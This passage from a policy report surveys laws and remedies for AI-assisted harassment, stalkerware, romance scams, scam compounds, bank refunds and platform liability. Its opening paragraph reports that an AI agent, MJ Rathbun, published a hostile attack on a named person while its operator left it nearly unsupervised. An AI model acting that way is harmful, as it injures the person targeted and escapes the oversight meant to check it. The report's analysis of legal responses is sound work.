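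MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh probably falls outside both stalking laws. If the operator's account is true, they had no plans involving him, and one hostile post is hardly a course of conduct. Shambaugh could consider suing for defamation, but a private individual in the United States generally has to prove at least negligence. Telling an agent not to back down and then leaving it almost unsupervised might count as negligence.

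A gap in the law would remain if an agent harassed someone repeatedly while its operator was not monitoring it. Legislators could make it an offence to keep an agent running after a clear warning that it is harassing someone. The victim would need a way to reach the operator, such as through the company that hosts the agent's account.

### Removing images and stopping stalkerware sales

American victims can now get some material removed without identifying the person who posted it. According to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, the criminal ban in the Take It Down Act, the law used against James Strahler, took effect in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), which enforces this duty, has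 opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply. Its chairman wrote to 15 companies beforehand, including Meta, X and Match Group.

A platform that fails to comply with the Take It Down Act can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC suggests in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that platforms number each removal request so that victims can track it.

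The 48-hour rule covers only intimate images, so it doesn't help a victim whose stalker has posted her address or accused her of theft. A stalker with an image generator can also produce a new picture in less than a minute, and the victim has to send another request because the new picture isn't an identical copy. Email services are exempt from the removal duty, so it doesn't cover pictures that he emails to her boss.

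The FTC has also acted against companies that sell stalkerware. In 2021 it banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It made them delete the data they had collected and notify the owners of the monitored phones. In December 2025 it refused Zuckerman's request to lift or loosen the ban. Selling or advertising software designed mainly for secret interception is a federal crime, but prosecutions are rare. Bryan Fleming, who founded the monitoring company pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in January 2026.

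Sellers often describe their products as tools for parents or employers, which makes it harder to prove what the products are really for. Shutting down a seller also doesn't stop an abuser who uses a shared password or an ordinary location app.

### Prosecuting fraud

American prosecutors usually charge scammers with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to take money or property by deception. It carries up to 20 years in prison. In England and Wales, fraud by false representation carries up to 10 years.

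Automation makes little difference to what prosecutors must prove. The operator set up the scheme and planned to collect the money, so his intent is clear even if he never read a message. He can't plausibly blame the agent for inventing a sick mother if he gave it a bank account to collect money for her hospital fees.

Two brothers from Ghana, Jamal and Kamal Abubakari, and an American woman, Amanda Joy Opoku-Boachie, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026) reports that the scheme took more than $9 million from over 130 people, an average of roughly $69,000 each. In some cases, the defendants used AI-driven video to appear as the people they were pretending to be. They are due to be sentenced in February 2027, according to allAfrica's *Ghanaian Twins, American Face 20-Year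 Jail Term Over $9m Romance Fraud* (2026).

The AI video doesn't seem to have been essential to the charges. In May, the Justice Department's *Ghanaian Nationals Indicted for Romance Fraud Scams* described the fake personas and the wire transfers without mentioning AI. The accounts of the pleas also don't show how many victims saw the video or whether they paid because of it.

The authorities had arrested all three defendants in Virginia, so prosecutors didn't need to request extradition. They did need to in a related case against Frederick Kumi, whom they accuse of using AI-driven video to pose as women. Kumi was arrested in Ghana in December 2025 and reached the United States seven months later, according to the Justice Department's *Ghanaian National Extradited to U.S. to Face Accusations*. He faces charges over more than $8 million taken from over 80 people and has not been convicted.

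Seven months is a long wait, but Ghana did cooperate. Prosecutors have much less chance of arresting a Chinese or Russian intelligence officer who stays at home, because neither country extradites its own citizens. An indictment may still restrict where he can travel, and his targets may learn from it who was behind the persona.

### Action against scam compounds

American authorities have put much more effort into pursuing scam compounds since November 2025, when prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service launched a joint strike force. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* reports that by April 2026 the strike force had charged two managers of the Shunda compound in Myanmar and seized 503 fake investment websites, along with a Telegram channel used to recruit workers for a compound in Cambodia. The Treasury also imposed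 sanctions on Kok An, a Cambodian senator, which block any assets he has in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with him.

The Shunda case shows how quickly operators can relocate. The Karen National Liberation Army, an armed group, seized the compound in November 2025. According to investigators, its two managers moved to a compound in Cambodia and tried to start again. Thai police arrested them on immigration charges in early 2026 as they were returning to Myanmar. Operators at another compound, Tai Chang, launched a new version of their fake trading website after the strike force seized the old one.

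FBI agents investigating the Shunda compound relied heavily on thousands of phones and hard drives from the site and on interviews with dozens of former workers. In a case against a small group using AI agents, investigators might have devices to search but no former workers to interview.

Police have also raided scam centres elsewhere. Fox News' *Justice Department takes action against overseas scam centers targeting Americans* reports 276 arrests at nine or more centres in an operation involving police from Dubai, China and Thailand. During a "Disruption Week", companies voluntarily interrupted millions of accounts used by criminals in Southeast Asia, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). Neither figure measures how much fraud the operations prevented.

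The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 November that it had taken action against more than 800 defendants since March, and that the FBI had seized nearly $17 billion. Much of that is probably bitcoin, worth about $15 billion at the time, that prosecutors moved to forfeit in October 2025. Prosecutors accuse the bitcoin's alleged owner, Chen Zhi of Cambodia's Prince Group, of running compounds with forced labour. The company denies this. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China rather than the United States.

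The Justice Department's own *Scam Center Strike Force* page lists a much smaller sum, $1.08 billion in restrained cryptocurrency, equal to about 15% of the cryptocurrency investment losses that Americans reported for 2025. Restraining the money only stops anyone from moving it. Prosecutors must then persuade a court to order its forfeiture, and victims must document their losses and apply for a share.

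Warning people during a scam may help them more than arresting the scammer later. Under Operation Level Up, investigators identify victims who are still sending money and contact them. By March 2026 they had notified 8,935 people, 77% of whom hadn't realised they were being scammed. They referred 93 for help because they were at risk of suicide. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved about $563 million, or $63,000 per person. The estimate depends on guesses about how much more each victim would have sent, but saving even a fraction of that would justify contacting them.

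### Getting money back from the criminals

Courts usually order convicted fraudsters to repay their victims, though the victims may not receive the money. In the Ohio cases linked to the Abubakari brothers, Otuo Amponsah was sentenced to nine years in prison and ordered to pay $3.3 million. Another defendant, Abdoul Issaka Assimiou, must pay $220,485 to 15 victims, an average of about $14,700 each, according to the Justice Department's *Parma Man Sentenced to Prison for Fraud Conspiracy that Targeted the Elderly*. In a separate case, the Justice Department announced that a man extradited from Ghana had agreed to pay $10.1 million in restitution.

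A restitution order creates a debt, but the offender may have already spent the money and may be in prison for years. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that offenders owed $110 billion in federal restitution, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. Victims therefore have a much better chance of recovering their money if the police freeze assets early or a bank has to reimburse them.

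### Refunds for payments the victim made

Banks have long had to refund many payments that a thief makes with a stolen password. But in a romance-baiting scam, the victim sends the money herself, and the bank can argue that it followed her instructions. Britain has gone furthest in requiring banks to refund these payments too.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters tricked into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. Regulators cut this limit from a proposed £415,000 after industry pressure, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* notes that banks can choose to pay more. Banks may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither rule applies to people whose vulnerability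 made them less able to protect themselves.

The sending and receiving banks each pay half. That gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mule accounts, because it now loses money when a fraudster uses one.

Banks repaid £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Only 3% of claims failed because the customer hadn't taken enough care. But the average loss across the roughly 301,500 qualifying claims was only about £1,200, so most probably involved scams very different from long romance-baiting ones.

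Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) gives a less favourable figure for a wider set of bank-transfer scams, including those outside the rules, where the reimbursed share rose from 54% to 65%. The scheme doesn't cover payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts, which are common routes in romance-baiting. If a British victim sends £10,000 to a mule account and £50,000 through an exchange to the scammer as cryptocurrency, her bank must repay at least £9,900, about a sixth of the £60,000 she lost.

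Victims of long deceptions may also miss the scheme's 13-month limit for reporting a scam to their bank. If cheap agents make it worthwhile to take £80 from each of thousands of people, the £100 deduction could leave all of them without reimbursement.

Frontier found that the value of scams was about 21% lower after the scheme began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving an estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. But the rules applied to every bank at once, so there are no similar banks without them to compare against. The biggest falls were at banks that started with the most fraud, which fits the idea that the new incentive worked, but unusually high figures also tend to fall on their own.

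The evaluation covered only the first year and used data from December 2025, when many victims of long scams wouldn't yet have reported them or even realised they had been deceived. It therefore can't show whether the rules reduced the longest scams.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of the reckless behaviour that critics feared refunds would encourage. Few claims were rejected, but that could also mean that banks apply the caution rule leniently, and only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the scheme. Still, it seems unlikely that the chance of getting £85,000 back would make many people less careful about starting a romance that could be fake.

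Other countries have chosen quite different rules:

| Place | Who pays when the victim sent the money herself | Limits | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks, half each | £85,000; no cryptocurrency or international payments | In force, with early results |
| Australia | A bank, phone company or platform that failed in its duties | No automatic refund | Law since 2025, but duties depend on further government rules |
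| Singapore | Usually nobody | Shared-responsibility rules cover certain phishing scams, not romance or investment scams | In force since December 2024 |
| European Union | Under the new rules, the bank, if the fraudster impersonated it | Most romance and investment scams fall outside this refund | Agreed in November 2025, with a long transition |
| United States | Usually nobody | Federal protection covers unauthorised electronic transfers | No general federal duty to refund |

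Australia's Scams Prevention Framework could help with campaigns that use several channels because it is meant to cover social media and messaging services as well as banks and phone companies. But a victim would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable steps, and she may not know what its systems detected. Serious breaches can bring penalties of more than A$50 million. There aren't yet enough decided claims to compare the framework with Britain's refunds.

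Under Singapore's shared-responsibility rules, a bank bears the loss from a covered phishing scam if it neglected specified duties, such as sending alerts about payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. A separate law is more useful for someone who trusts a persona completely. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's transfers for 30 days if the police reasonably believe she is about to pay a scammer. The police can extend the order up to five times, and she can still get money for living expenses. Because the order overrides an adult's decision about her own savings, disapproval of her relationship should not be enough to justify it.

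The planned EU rules would let a bank recover money from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. This provision would give platforms a reason to act on reports, but it would not entitle the victim of a romance scam involving a fake investor to a refund.

The main US federal rules on electronic transfers protect customers when someone else makes a payment without their permission, but generally not when they send the money themselves, as Jean Booth did to Donnie. Banks argue that covering such payments would encourage false claims and raise costs for other customers. Consumer groups reply that banks can spot unusual payments and close mule accounts, which customers can't do. Britain's early results support the consumer groups, at least for ordinary bank transfers.

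American tax law also treats similar victims differently. IRS lawyers advised in 2025 that people who lost money in a fake investment could often deduct it from their taxable income because they had been trying to make a profit, but that people who sent money to a lover who claimed to have an emergency generally couldn't.

### Claims against platforms and AI developers

Victims may prefer to sue a company that they can find and that has money. Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else supplied. Platforms argue that without this protection, they would have to remove anything that might lead to a lawsuit, including honest complaints and lawful dating profiles.

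The protection can extend to claims about an app's design, as it did in Matthew Herrick's case. His former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to his home or workplace expecting sex. Herrick argued that the app was dangerously designed because Grindr couldn't keep an abuser off it. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his claims, mainly because they depended on what the former boyfriend had posted.

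Section 230 does not bar every claim against a platform. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), an appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged fatal driving, because the claim concerned the company's own design. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who had lost money to fraudulent Facebook advertisements could sue Meta for breaking its promises to users, but not for negligence. A victim therefore has a better chance with a claim about a platform's own design or promises than with a general complaint that it failed to stop the fraud.

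AI developers have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection, because the law doesn't cover material that a company helped create, and a model writes new text instead of displaying what someone posted. A developer can reply that the message is the operator's, since the operator supplied the persona and instructions. Courts haven't fully settled the question. The Chinese dating-app studio would have little chance of protection, since it created the personas itself.

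Even without Section 230, a scam victim suing a developer for negligence would have to prove that it could foresee fraud and failed to take reasonable precautions. Her case is strongest if the company ignored reports about a particular user, as the California woman suing OpenAI alleges it did with reports about her former boyfriend, and weaker if each request looked like harmless flirting. The developer could answer that a criminal chose to misuse a general-purpose tool, and that holding developers liable would push them to inspect everyone's private conversations.

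A claim that the company helped commit the fraud is even harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that platforms had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their services like anyone else. Scam victims would probably have to show that the company knowingly gave the scammer more substantial help.

Product liability, which can apply even if a company wasn't careless, may suit victims of violence better than victims of fraud. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. But American courts generally don't award damages under product law for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules explicitly include software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, including medically recognised psychological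 harm, but not savings sent to a scammer.

The developer of an open-weight model has another defence, because it can't control downloaded copies. A victim could still argue that the developer should have tested the model for this use before release. But she would have to show that better precautions would have stopped the operator, who could have removed them or chosen another model.

### Rules on manipulation and disclosing AI

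Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort someone's behaviour and lead them into a decision that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or financial circumstances. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

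The ban doesn't depend on whether any single message is false, so it could apply to an app designed to exploit lonely people. But a developer whose model someone else misused would argue that it never designed the system to manipulate anyone. The ban is therefore more useful against a company like the dating-app studio, if it sold to Europeans, than against the developer of a general model or a criminal who is already breaking fraud law.

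Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk directly to people in the EU have had to design them to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This duty also covers systems built on open-weight models. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, so disclosure should weaken some deceptions. It would also have exposed every automated persona in the dating apps.

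Since January 2026, California has had a similar rule for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they are talking to a human. A user harmed by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Total damages could be large for an app with thousands of customers.

Older consumer law can also apply to such an app. In 2014 the FTC made JDI Dating, a British company, pay $616,165 over fake profiles used to encourage people to buy subscriptions. The company had misled customers about whether real people wanted to meet them, so the FTC didn't need a law about AI.

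Opponents of disclosure duties argue that scammers will ignore them while honest companies bear the cost and the repeated notices. Notices could even help scammers if people come to assume that anyone without one is human. But the dating-app studio needed Apple and Google to distribute its apps, and either company could require proof of disclosure before listing an app. A scammer running an open-weight model from a rented flat doesn't need their approval, so the target still can't treat the absence of a notice as evidence that the sender is human.
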